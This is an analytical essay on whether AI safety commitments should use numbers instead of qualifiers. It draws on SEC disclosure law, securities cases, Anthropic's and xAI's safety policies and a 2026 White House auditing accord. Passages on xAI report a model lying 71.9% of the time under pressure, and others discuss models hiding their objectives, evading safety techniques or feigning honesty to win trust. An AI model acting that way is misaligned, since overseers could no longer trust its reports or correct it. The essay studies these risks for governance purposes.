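Other SEC rules use numbers more firmly. The table gives the main tests as the SEC amended them in 2020:

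| Question | Number | Judgement that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Is a subsidiary "significant" under Regulation S-X? | More than 10% of the group on a test of investment, assets or income | Whether revenue is "material" enough for part of the income test to apply |
| May a company leave a damages claim out of its report on legal proceedings under Regulation S-K? | Yes, if the claim is for no more than 10% of current assets | Whether a larger claim, or one that is not mainly about money, is "material" |
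| Must it report an environmental case brought by a government? | Yes, unless it expects a penalty below $300,000, or below a higher limit of its own choosing | Whether it "reasonably believes" the penalty will be that small |

A company may set its own threshold for disclosing environmental cases, up to $1 million or 1% of its current assets, whichever is lower. A firm with $60 million in current assets could choose a threshold of up to $600,000. The company must publicly disclose the threshold and have reason to think it will still lead the company to disclose every material case.

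The income test shows how a numeric threshold can give a misleading result. Before 2020, a subsidiary could qualify as "significant" on its share of income alone. If a large group had a bad year and earned only $1 million, a tiny subsidiary with a profit of $150,000 qualified. The SEC kept the 10% income threshold but now usually requires the subsidiary to account for more than 10% of the group's revenue as well, with an exception for groups without material revenue.

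These numbers work partly because companies already produce audited accounts, and partly because they are used for fairly small matters. A company that wrongly leaves a subsidiary off a list has usually done investors little harm. Following the numbers also doesn't excuse a misleading statement elsewhere. A company can leave a small lawsuit out of its legal proceedings disclosure and still commit fraud by telling investors that nobody is suing it.

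The SEC's 2023 rule on cyberattacks combines a fixed deadline with the open standard of materiality. A company has four business days to report a material incident, counted from when it decides that the incident is material, and it must decide "without unreasonable delay". *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) looks to cybersecurity for lessons about reporting AI incidents. An AI rule built the same way would have the same weakness, because a company that takes three weeks to decide can still report on time.

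### "Meaningful" cautionary statements

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects a company from private lawsuits over an incorrect forecast if the company accompanied the forecast with "meaningful cautionary statements". These must identify "important factors" that could make the results differ materially from the forecast. Congress did not define "meaningful", so courts have had to separate useful warnings from boilerplate (standard wording that would fit almost any company).

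*Harris v. Ivax* (1999) concerned a generic drug maker that told investors in August 1996 that its worst problems were behind it, then lost $179 million in a single quarter. More than half of the loss came from writing down the value of businesses it had bought. Its warnings covered many risks of the generic drug trade but not the write-down. The appeals court still ruled for Ivax, holding that a company does not have to predict the exact cause of its failure as long as it warns of risks of similar significance. It also held that a meaningful warning protects a company even if its managers knew the forecast was false.

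*Asher v. Baxter* (2004) reached the opposite result, at least at an early stage. Baxter, a medical products company, had forecast strong growth for 2002 and then reported disappointing results. Its warnings were specific to its business, but the investors alleged that it already had trouble with its kidney-treatment division and had destroyed several batches of another product after a sterility failure. Judge Frank Easterbrook, who wrote the opinion, thought Baxter might have left out the most important risks it faced when it made the forecast. He noted that its warnings had stayed the same while its problems changed. The court therefore let the case continue so that the investors could obtain internal documents.

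The forecast in *Slayton v. American Express* (2010) itself contained a qualifier. After losing about $180 million on risky bonds in the first quarter of 2001, American Express told investors that losses for the rest of the year should be "substantially lower". In July it announced a further charge of $826 million. It had warned that the market for such bonds could deteriorate and cause more losses. The appeals court thought this came close to saying that there would be losses if the investments lost money. The company had also repeated the warning after its staff received worse news about the bonds. The court did not find the warning meaningful, but American Express still won because the Act also protects a forecast unless investors can show that the company knew it was false.

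None of these courts produced a formula, but the cases suggest two checks for outsiders. They can check whether the warning names a risk that this company faces and most others do not, and they can compare successive reports to see whether the wording changed when the company's situation did. Readers of system cards could do the same with the sections on a model's limitations. If a developer described the limits of its biology tests in the same words for four models in a row, while the models became much more capable, the description would deserve little trust.

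*Ivax* and *Baxter* are harder to reconcile on the role of the company's knowledge. A strict reading of *Ivax* would let a company forecast success while expecting failure, if its list of risks was good enough. *Baxter* at least requires the company to include the major risks at the time of the forecast, though investors may need its internal documents to find out what those were.

### Why vague safety claims can be legally safer

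Courts treat some statements as puffery, meaning praise so general that no reasonable investor would rely on it. Investors can't sue over puffery, even if the company didn't believe it. The reasoning is sensible, since everyone expects a company to speak well of itself. But the rule gives a company's lawyers a reason to remove from its safety claims the details that would let an outsider check them.

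Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, describes a case in which a company said it wanted to "get as close to perfection as possible" on safety. The court held that this was only vague optimism. The company also claimed that its safety "bears out in the statistics" and cited "objective numbers" on the low likelihood of injury. The court found those statements specific enough to sue over, but still dismissed the case. Investors who sue over a specific claim must also meet the law's other requirements, such as showing that the claim was false.

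Massey Energy, a coal company, told investors that safety came first and cited its low rate of injuries. In 2010 an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 people. In 2012 a federal judge let a lawsuit by investors proceed, in which they alleged, among other things, that the published injury rate was false. The health insurer Cigna had told investors in general terms that it had policies for complying with regulations, before regulators found serious failures in its Medicare business. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), an appeals court rejected the investors' claims because the statements were too generic to rely on. Many sentences in AI safety policies are similarly generic. For example, OpenAI's promise to tailor its safeguards "as appropriate" is probably too vague for an investor to sue over.

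Cases about AI products mostly follow this division. Today's General Counsel's *AI Washing Lawsuits Expand the Boundaries of Securities Fraud Risk* reports that one court separated general optimism about an AI model from precise claims about how the model responded to economic changes. Daily Journal reports that the court in a case against GigaCloud dismissed "vague corporate-speak" about the company's technology as puffery.

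The distinction is not always so clear. Law360's *2025's defining AI securities litigation* (2026) describes a case about a self-driving vehicle in which the company had made much the same claim in technical terms and in plain English. The challenge to the technical version survived an early motion to dismiss, but the challenge to the plain version did not. Law360 attributes this to judges' reluctance to assess specialised terms without expert evidence. A challenge can also fail when the statement includes a number. National Law Review reports that a court dismissed a case against a software company whose challenged statements included "we already have 14 AI features available to our customers".

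Two features of the law reduce the incentive to be vague. First, warnings must be specific to earn the protection of the 1995 Act, so a company benefits from describing its risks in detail, even if it benefits from being vague about its virtues. Second, investors can sue over a false statement only if it is material. Few investors would have traded shares over Anthropic's three-day delay to an evaluation, for example. A company that promises a test every three months is therefore less exposed to lawsuits than it might fear.

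Silence is often the safest choice. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't use the SEC's main anti-fraud rule to sue a company for a pure omission, meaning one that makes none of the company's statements misleading. Under that rule, a developer that publishes nothing about a failed safety test is therefore in a stronger legal position than one that publishes a slightly inaccurate account. Only a separate duty to publish removes this advantage.

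### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic made its registration statement public on October 26, 2026, to prepare for selling shares on the stock market. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the statement's 335 pages cover risk factors. A chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) gives the length of that section as 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's.

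The length of a risk disclosure is weak evidence that its warnings are meaningful, because a company can hide an important warning among hundreds of routine ones, as Marshall feared in *TSC*. Some of Anthropic's warnings could come from any leading developer, such as the warning that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Others are specific to Anthropic's situation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports a warning that Anthropic's models write much of its code and increasingly perform its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. Anthropic also disclosed that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

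A warning that something "may" happen can be checked against whether it had already happened. Courts have let investors sue when a company described something as a possibility after it had occurred. In 2023 an appeals court allowed such a case against Facebook, which had warned that outsiders could misuse its users' data. The investors said the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had already done so when Facebook gave the warning. If Anthropic's internal records showed that its measurements of alignment had already become less reliable by October, "may decline" could be misleading in the same way. There is no public evidence that the measurements had become less reliable by then.

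The 1995 Act's protection for forecasts does not apply to an initial public offering, though an older court-made doctrine gives some protection to forecasts with specific warnings. Once a registration statement takes effect, the company is also liable to investors for material errors in it, even honest ones. A safety claim in a registration statement carries more legal risk than the same claim in a blog post, which may be why Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found so much of the filing to be boilerplate. He also thought it understated both the danger of the technology and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

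Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states the company's broadest commitment on its cover. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people "materially affected" by its conduct, and its stated purpose, the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. "Materially" here cannot mean important to an investor, since the people affected may own no shares. The duty is also discretionary because the text doesn't say how much weight each consideration gets, so a director could favour profit or caution and claim to have balanced the interests.

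The filing is more useful when read alongside Anthropic's safety policy. Cooley's *New state AI laws create dual misrepresentation risk* (2026), a law firm's briefing, warns that a company whose safety framework and securities filings diverge may face claims under AI laws as well as laws on securities, fraud or consumer protection. Anthropic's policy treats the rapid automation of AI research as a danger requiring strong safeguards. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, this automation is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Both documents can be accurate, since a company may pursue something it considers dangerous. But Anthropic has also told investors that it may soon meet its threshold for AI research, so it would now struggle to argue that the threshold is a distant possibility.

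Investors can enforce such statements only to protect their money. To recover damages for fraud, they generally have to show that they lost money when the truth came out. If Anthropic skipped a promised safety test to release a model early, and the release raised its share price, its shareholders would have no loss to sue over, even if the release put the public at serious risk.

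## Whether qualifiers should be replaced by numbers

Since investors can rarely enforce them, most safety commitments still depend on readers noticing when a company breaks one. A common proposal for making this easier is to replace words like "significant" with numbers. The argument for it has four premises:

1. A commitment binds a company only if somebody can recognise a breach.
2. Qualifiers prevent people from recognising one.
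3. A number can capture the risk that the qualifier stands for.
4. The company will keep to the number after publishing it.

Each premise needs its own evidence, because a number could make a breach obvious and still measure the wrong thing, and a developer could remove even a well-chosen number from its policy before it mattered.

### Recognising a breach

By late 2025, twelve AI companies had published frontier safety policies, as they had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve policies for SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing provision for each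 criterion would score 54%.

Vague wording is only partly responsible for the low totals, since many criteria concern things that a policy may leave out, such as an internal audit. Two narrower results are more relevant here. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for putting numbers on their capability thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues give "meaningful uplift" as a typical example of what the companies wrote instead. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues conclude that such commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

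Stelling and colleagues also found that most policies use discretionary phrases, such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", for important actions like pausing development. Numbers would not fix this, because a company that writes "We may pause if a model scores above 80%" still has not committed to pausing.

The study's own scores show that a number can be as vague as a word. A policy gets 25% on a criterion it "partially" addresses and 50% on one it "moderately" addresses, and the study acknowledges that reasonable evaluators might disagree about which word applies. Readers can check the scores mainly because SaferAI published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780.

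Anthropic's review of its first policy, in October 2024, is better evidence for the first two premises. Besides the tests that it finished three days late, Anthropic reported two other departures from specific requirements:

| The 2023 policy required | What Anthropic did | What changed in version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests every three months | Finished the latest round three days late | The interval became six months |
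| Particular placeholder tasks for testing autonomy | Used other tasks, which it considered stronger evidence | Anthropic clarified whether a change of tasks also requires a change of policy |
| A sixfold safety buffer | Did not design its tests in one domain to establish the buffer | Anthropic noted that it could not yet predict the buffer with confidence |

Anthropic also admitted that some tests had not used basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. It judged the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models to be low. An outsider can easily see that a three-day delay is a minor breach, but would need the test data to judge whether the risk was low.

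Specific wording made these shortfalls easy for Anthropic to recognise and hard to explain away, but the public learned of them only because Anthropic chose to report them. Nobody outside the company knew when it ran its tests, so outsiders could not have used the three-month limit to detect a breach if Anthropic had kept quiet.

The first premise also has a counterexample. Anthropic credits its old policy with pushing it to build filters against weapons-related conversations, because staff had to treat such safeguards as a condition of launching a model. Anthropic added the filters without establishing that a model had crossed the threshold. A vague commitment can therefore influence a company that wants to keep it, even if no outsider could prove a breach. But outsiders can't tell such a company from one that ignores its policy, so the premise still holds for commitments meant to reassure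 them. Stelling and colleagues similarly suggest that current policies may work better as internal tools than as a way to hold companies to account.

### Standards that somebody applies later

Laws contain many qualifiers and are still enforced. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the law professor Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. A rule against driving faster than 55 miles an hour sets the limit in advance, whereas under a standard against driving at an "excessive" speed, a court decides afterwards what was excessive on that road on that day.

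A standard can therefore be checked if somebody with the evidence later applies it. The choice between rules and standards depends largely on cost. Rules are more expensive to write because lawmakers have to research the right limit in advance. Standards are more expensive to use, both for courts and for people who need advice on what a court might decide. Kaplow concluded that rules make more sense for conduct that happens often in much the same way, and standards for conduct that is rare or varied.

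Suppose, using invented figures, that a rule costs $1 million to write and $10,000 to apply to each case, while a standard costs $100,000 to write and $100,000 to apply to each case. After ten cases, each has cost $1.1 million, and from then on the rule is cheaper. But if the rule goes out of date after five cases, it will have cost $1.05 million, compared with $600,000 for the standard.

AI companies run the same kinds of biological tests on one model after another, which favours a rule. But the tests go out of date quickly, which favours a standard. Incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face are rare and hard to describe in advance, so a standard suits them better.

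The comparison assumes that someone other than the driver decides what speed was excessive. If drivers judged their own speed, the standard would be easy to apply but would have little effect, because they could always find that their speed was reasonable. Deliberately vague terms can work in merger agreements because each side can take the other to court, where a judge decides what the terms mean. The second premise is therefore false as a general claim about qualifiers, but it is close to true of most AI safety policies, because the company that makes the promise usually also decides what the qualifier means.

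### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's early policy shows how a precise number can fail even when its purpose is clear. The company could not test a model continuously during training, so it tested after each fourfold increase in effective compute. To keep a model from becoming dangerous between tests, the tests had to trigger a warning while the model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level.

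Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, the alarm has to go off at 10 units. A model that passes at just under 10 units will be tested again before it reaches 40, which leaves some room below 60.

The arithmetic works only if somebody can predict what a model will be able to do with six times the effective compute. Anthropic reported in 2024 that it could not make such predictions with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. Version 2.0 dropped the fixed buffer and replaced the prespecified tests with an overall argument about each threshold. Anthropic concluded from the first year that the policy generally needed more flexibility, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

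SaferAI criticised the change at the time, objecting that Anthropic had moved from precise thresholds to qualitative descriptions, which left the public to trust the company instead of checking what it did. The criticism is fair from an outsider's position, because someone who disagrees with an overall argument can't point to a line the company crossed. But keeping a buffer that nobody could measure would have given outsiders only the appearance of a check. SaferAI's later study still ranked version 2.2, which kept the same approach, first among the twelve policies.

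Anthropic could have kept the prespecified tests and required stronger safeguards for any model that failed one, while still requiring the overall argument for models that passed them all. This would have addressed Anthropic's worry that fixed tests miss new risks, since passing them would never have been enough. But it could still have led to the excessive caution Anthropic worried about, because a harmless model that failed an outdated test would have triggered the safeguards. Whether the approach is worthwhile depends on how burdensome the safeguards are and how often they would be triggered unnecessarily, and Anthropic could have published figures for both.

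### xAI's limit on dishonest answers

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models, tried using numbers as conditions for release. In August 2025 it published a policy with two of them, and xAI (2025) kept both in an updated version that December. A model had to give dishonest answers less than half of the time on MASK, a public benchmark, and answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

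MASK tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch, gives an example in which the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The test also asks the model the same question neutrally, and counts a lie if the two answers differ.

About a week after publishing the policy, xAI released a coding model that gave dishonest answers 71.9% of the time, according to xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025). xAI wrote that this did "not currently pose serious concerns" because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. But the policy had no exception for coding models. Both the AI Lab Watch post and Drew's article for the technology news site The Information, *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*,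 concluded that xAI had broken its policy.

They needed no inside information for this, because the limit and the result were both public. If xAI had promised a "low" rate of dishonesty, it could have argued that 71.9% was low enough for a coding tool. Supporters of numerical limits want breaches to be this easy to establish.

xAI's other limit was just as precise but much harder to check. The company had developed the restricted questions for internal use with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the model card gave no result that it identified as the one the policy called for. It did report that the model answered none of the harmful requests on a broader refusal test, and completed 17% of the malicious tasks on AgentHarm, a benchmark for models that use software tools. Neither was clearly the test in the policy. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* also points out that xAI had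 not specified whether the 1 in 20 limit applied when users tried to get around the safeguards. A low average may offer little protection anyway, because someone who finds one reliable trick can use it every time.

The bigger dispute was about what the MASK limit was for. xAI used it as its condition for accepting the risk of losing control of a model, because it said a tendency to deceive could increase that risk. The AI Lab Watch post replied that MASK has almost nothing to do with the most serious version of the problem. The test measures whether a model will lie when its instructions push it towards a certain conclusion. A model with secret goals might answer every question honestly to earn its developers' trust. The post also argued that training a model to score well on MASK would make the score less meaningful.

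The 50% limit was also more lenient than it sounds, because evasive answers are not honest but don't count as lies. The older model Grok 2 lied on 63% of the questions and was honest on only 14%, and the rest were evasions and other responses. A model that lied on 49% of the questions and evaded the rest would have met xAI's limit without giving any honest answers.

The critics have the better argument about what a passing score proves. A failing score may still matter, because people who oversee a model need to be able to believe what it tells them. xAI suggested that its safety training may have contributed to the high rate by teaching the model to answer anything that did not show clear criminal intent. That explanation is plausible, but it does not make the answers more honest.

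xAI (2026) dropped both limits from the framework that took effect on June 30. Under the new text, the final decision about whether a model has reached a threshold reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". Two weeks later, xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reported a dishonesty rate of 0.67% and described it as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". For the next model, the rate was 1.90%, according to xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*. That is almost three times as high, but there was no longer a limit to compare it with.

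These rates come from a revised test, MASK-Rectified, which does not count a false answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. The change makes sense for questions like the one about mammoths. But readers can't compare 0.67% with 71.9%, because both the model and the grading changed. xAI could have solved this by grading the new model both ways and publishing both results.

### Keeping to the number

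xAI exceeded its limit on dishonesty about a week after setting it, left the limit in place for some ten months and then removed it. The June framework gives no reason for the removal. The legal risk had grown in the meantime, since California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. Such a law gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason not to publish any limit that outsiders could easily see them miss. There is no public evidence of which consideration, if either, influenced xAI.

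Anthropic also doubled its three-month interval to six months after missing it by three days. Its explanation was reasonable, because the extra days had let staff run better tests and a longer interval would avoid rushed ones. Still, outsiders can't rely much on a limit that the company can loosen after exceeding it.

The most important test of the fourth premise came in February 2026 with version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Under earlier versions, Anthropic was to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment and moved the most demanding safeguards to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic gave three main reasons:

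- Unclear thresholds. The preset levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such a study ended, more powerful models were available.
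- Slow governments. Anthropic had hoped that its findings would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its own uncertainty made the case weaker, and American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- Safeguards beyond one company's reach. RAND had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible", and expected that companies would need help from national security agencies.

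Anthropic could have kept its commitments by defining the higher levels of safeguards so that they were easy to meet. It rejected this option because it would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

The first reason only partly supports using numbers. Many of the unclear thresholds depended on qualifiers, and the repeated rewrites of the threshold for automated research suggest that some of the ambiguity was in the wording. But Anthropic's difficulty in biology was mostly in determining how dangerous its models were. If the threshold had been a gain of 20 percentage points in novices' success, Anthropic would still have needed the slow laboratory trial to measure the gain. The result would have been clearer, but it would have applied only to a model that newer ones had already overtaken.

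Anthropic has replaced the old commitments with a published "roadmap" of safety goals, and it grades its own progress towards them. By April 2026, it had reported meeting two of the goals. One was to launch some ambitious research projects, and Anthropic then replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves. Anyone with access to the company could check whether it had launched a project, but a company can launch a project and achieve very little, so the more detailed goals were an improvement.

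*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives a mixed assessment of the new policy by Williams and Freund, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI who were writing for themselves and not for the organisation. They worried that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also noted that Anthropic would still mostly be grading its own work. But they became more positive as they studied the policy, partly because Anthropic had kept its existing safeguards and promised more information about models it uses only internally. Overall, they thought it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to retain commitments it won't follow.

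Williams and Freund also pointed out that the pause commitment had always been conditional. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Critics nevertheless accused Anthropic of breaking a promise. Oliver Habryka recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He thought the old policy was unworkable and agreed that Anthropic should abandon it, but he thought a company should answer for breaking its promises even when breaking them is the right decision. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". After version 3.0 came out, he explained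 that he had meant only that the policy stated what the conditions were, not that they would never change.

Hubinger's distinction is fair, and it exposes the weakest part of the case for numbers. Clear wording makes a commitment easy to check, but it doesn't stop the company from changing the commitment. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, so version 3.0 did not violate the policy's literal terms. But if employees described the policy as binding, as Habryka recalls, people had good reason to rely on it and can reasonably say that a promise was broken.

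Replacing a qualifier with a number makes it easier for outsiders to see when a company backs out of an inconvenient commitment. Williams and Freund describe an incentive under the old policy not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. A company can act on that incentive by interpreting a qualifier generously, and outsiders may never notice. If the policy gave a number instead, the company would have to miss the limit openly or rewrite the policy, and anyone could see the change by comparing the two versions.

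That advantage is smaller when a company doesn't explain its revisions. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of "substantially accelerating". The next version referred only to "historical rates". They found no clear justification for this change or for similar ones at xAI, though Anthropic explained version 3.0 at length.

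### Which premises survive

The first premise holds for any commitment meant to reassure outsiders, provided they can also see the records. The second holds wherever a company is the only judge of its own qualifiers, which for now is the case for most of them. The third holds for things a company does, such as how often it tests its models, but nobody has yet found a number that measures a model's danger well enough to replace judgement. The fourth is false as a prediction about how companies behave.

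The argument for numbers is therefore much stronger for a company's actions than for its capability thresholds. Williams and Freund suggest commitments of this kind, including a minimum level of staff or spending for Anthropic's safety goals and a requirement that the board approve the release of models above a certain level of ability. A company could easily measure its compliance with either.

A company could also restrict how it revises its policy. It might promise to announce any weaker limit 90 days before the limit takes effect, and to judge every model by the limits in force when it began testing that model. The company could still abandon this promise, but under such a rule, xAI could not have released Grok Code Fast 1 by quietly raising the limit to 75% the day before. It would have had to hold the model back or release it in open breach of the policy.

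## Who judges whether the test is met

A company can also make a qualifier checkable by letting someone else apply it, as merging companies do when they leave Delaware judges to decide what counts as a "material adverse effect". Anyone judging an AI company's promise would need independence from the company, access to its evidence, a test clear enough to apply and a way to give the verdict consequences. Several people and institutions now have some of these, but probably none has them all.

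### Anthropic's officers and outside reviewers

Whether an Anthropic risk report gets an outside review depends on whether it is "significantly redacted" and whether it covers a "highly capable" model. The Responsible Scaling Officer, chief executive, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust decides the first question. The "or" provides some safeguard, since any one of them can apparently trigger a review over the others' objections. The second question has no such safeguard, because only the company's own conclusion counts.

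Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request an outside review of any risk report, even if neither condition is met. This may be the most useful check in the policy, because the Trust doesn't first have to show that anything is "significant". However, the review can be private.

Anthropic's rules bar the reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and their superiors from having a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at Anthropic. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers should also have reasons to be candid, so Anthropic rules out teams whose success depends "entirely" on continuing to work with it and similar companies. That exclusion would not cover a firm that earned 90% of its revenue from AI developers, though the firm might still fail the general requirement to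 have reasons to be candid.

Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it, and they see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on the strength of its reasoning, any disagreements, and whether the redactions affect those disagreements. They may criticise the company as long as they don't disclose its confidential information. Their comments help readers who can't see the redacted passages. In the first risk report under version 3, for example, the table of contents listed one appendix only as "Appendix redacted". A reviewer with the full text could judge whether a reasonable researcher would have found that appendix important, which outside readers can't do from the entry alone.

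However, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, not the reviewers, make the final decision. The rules for external review do not require a release to wait for the reviewers to finish.

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's "main procedural commitments". The reviewer could check whether Anthropic published its risk reports on time and sent them to the board. But the review excludes "substantive outcomes", so the reviewer would not assess whether Anthropic was right that a model fell below a threshold. Anthropic does not promise to publish the result.

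Employees are another possible check. In version 3.4, Anthropic promised to share unredacted risk reports with "a large number" of them, and specified "at least 200". The figure makes the phrase checkable, but the previous version had promised to share the reports with all regular-clearance staff, which was just as easy to check and covered more people. Anthropic explained that some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. The figure also doesn't specify which employees are included, and 200 safety researchers would be a stronger check than 200 people from sales.

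Employees who think Anthropic has broken the policy can report it anonymously, and since early 2026 they have also been able to make informal inquiries. The board receives a quarterly summary of reports. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a "material safety risk", it must tell the board promptly and "may" tell the public. Even if two hundred employees agreed that a report was significantly redacted, people outside the company might not hear about it.

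### The White House accord

In September 2026 six companies promised to bring in outside judges. President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, quotes its central promise of "robust internal controls". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers:

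- The company sets up controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
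- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Nobody defined "robust", but the accord does give the word a judge outside the company. It did not originally include any dates. The companies agreed on some in December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists from a White House statement:

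| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

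Outsiders can easily check whether a company has announced a roadmap, but they can check whether it has hired an auditor only if it names the auditor. A company that promised only to aim to hold a board meeting can keep its word without holding one. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work.

The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards they would presumably apply, which is awkward. The standards are also internal, so if each company writes its own, a company with undemanding standards could pass its audit more easily than a stricter rival.

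Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports that the administration announced no way to enforce it. Basu (2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells this kind of assessment, points out in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord does not define who may conduct an audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that designed its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that it excludes the main risks, and still keep its promise. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) adds that careful auditors need protection from rivals who undercut them by doing less. The problem they describe is real, although both writers work for firms that might gain from stricter rules.

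Financial auditing had the same problem. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred accounting firms from designing a public company's financial systems while auditing its accounts, and set up a board to inspect auditors. The accord has no equivalent of either measure for AI auditors.

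### What an auditor can give an opinion on

Even an independent auditor needs definite criteria to audit against. ISAE 3000, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's standard for assurance work other than ordinary financial audits, requires an auditor to check that the criteria are "suitable" before accepting the job. It lists five characteristics of suitable criteria and excludes vague descriptions of expectations. Readers of the auditor's report must also be able to see the criteria.

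OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is a fair test case because it is more specific than most thresholds.

| Characteristic | What it requires | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The result helps readers make decisions | Met, because readers want to know whether novices could make a weapon |
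| Completeness | The criteria omit nothing that could change those decisions | Partly met, because it names the novices and the baseline but not the amount of help |
| Reliability | Different auditors would reach reasonably consistent results | Not met, because one might call a gain of 5 percentage points meaningful and another might require 20 |
| Neutrality | The criteria do not favour one answer | Doubtful, because OpenAI can decide what is meaningful after seeing the results |
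| Understandability | Readers can tell what the conclusion means | Partly met, because two readers could take "meaningful" differently |

An auditor who followed the standard would probably have to refuse to certify that a model was below this threshold unless OpenAI first supplied a decision rule. The refusal would be useful because the public would learn that the threshold was not ready for an audit.

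The rule doesn't require a number. The equivalent American standard, from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), requires "measurability" but accepts qualitative measurements if they are reasonably consistent. Method 9 smoke readings would qualify because trained observers mostly agree. A numerical test can still fail on relevance. Amazon's 10-point rule for "material" uplift is highly reliable but less clearly relevant, because its link to actual danger is unknown.

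Auditors may certify that a company followed its procedure without judging whether the test was met. For example, they can easily use minutes and dates to check the claim "The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the test results before release". This has some value, but Desai warns that customers might mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement. Auditors also offer two levels of confidence. With "reasonable assurance", the auditor gives a positive opinion that the statement is correct. With "limited assurance", the auditor does less work and reports only that nothing suggested the statement was wrong. If a company advertises an "independent audit" without giving the level, readers can't tell how thoroughly the auditor checked the statement.

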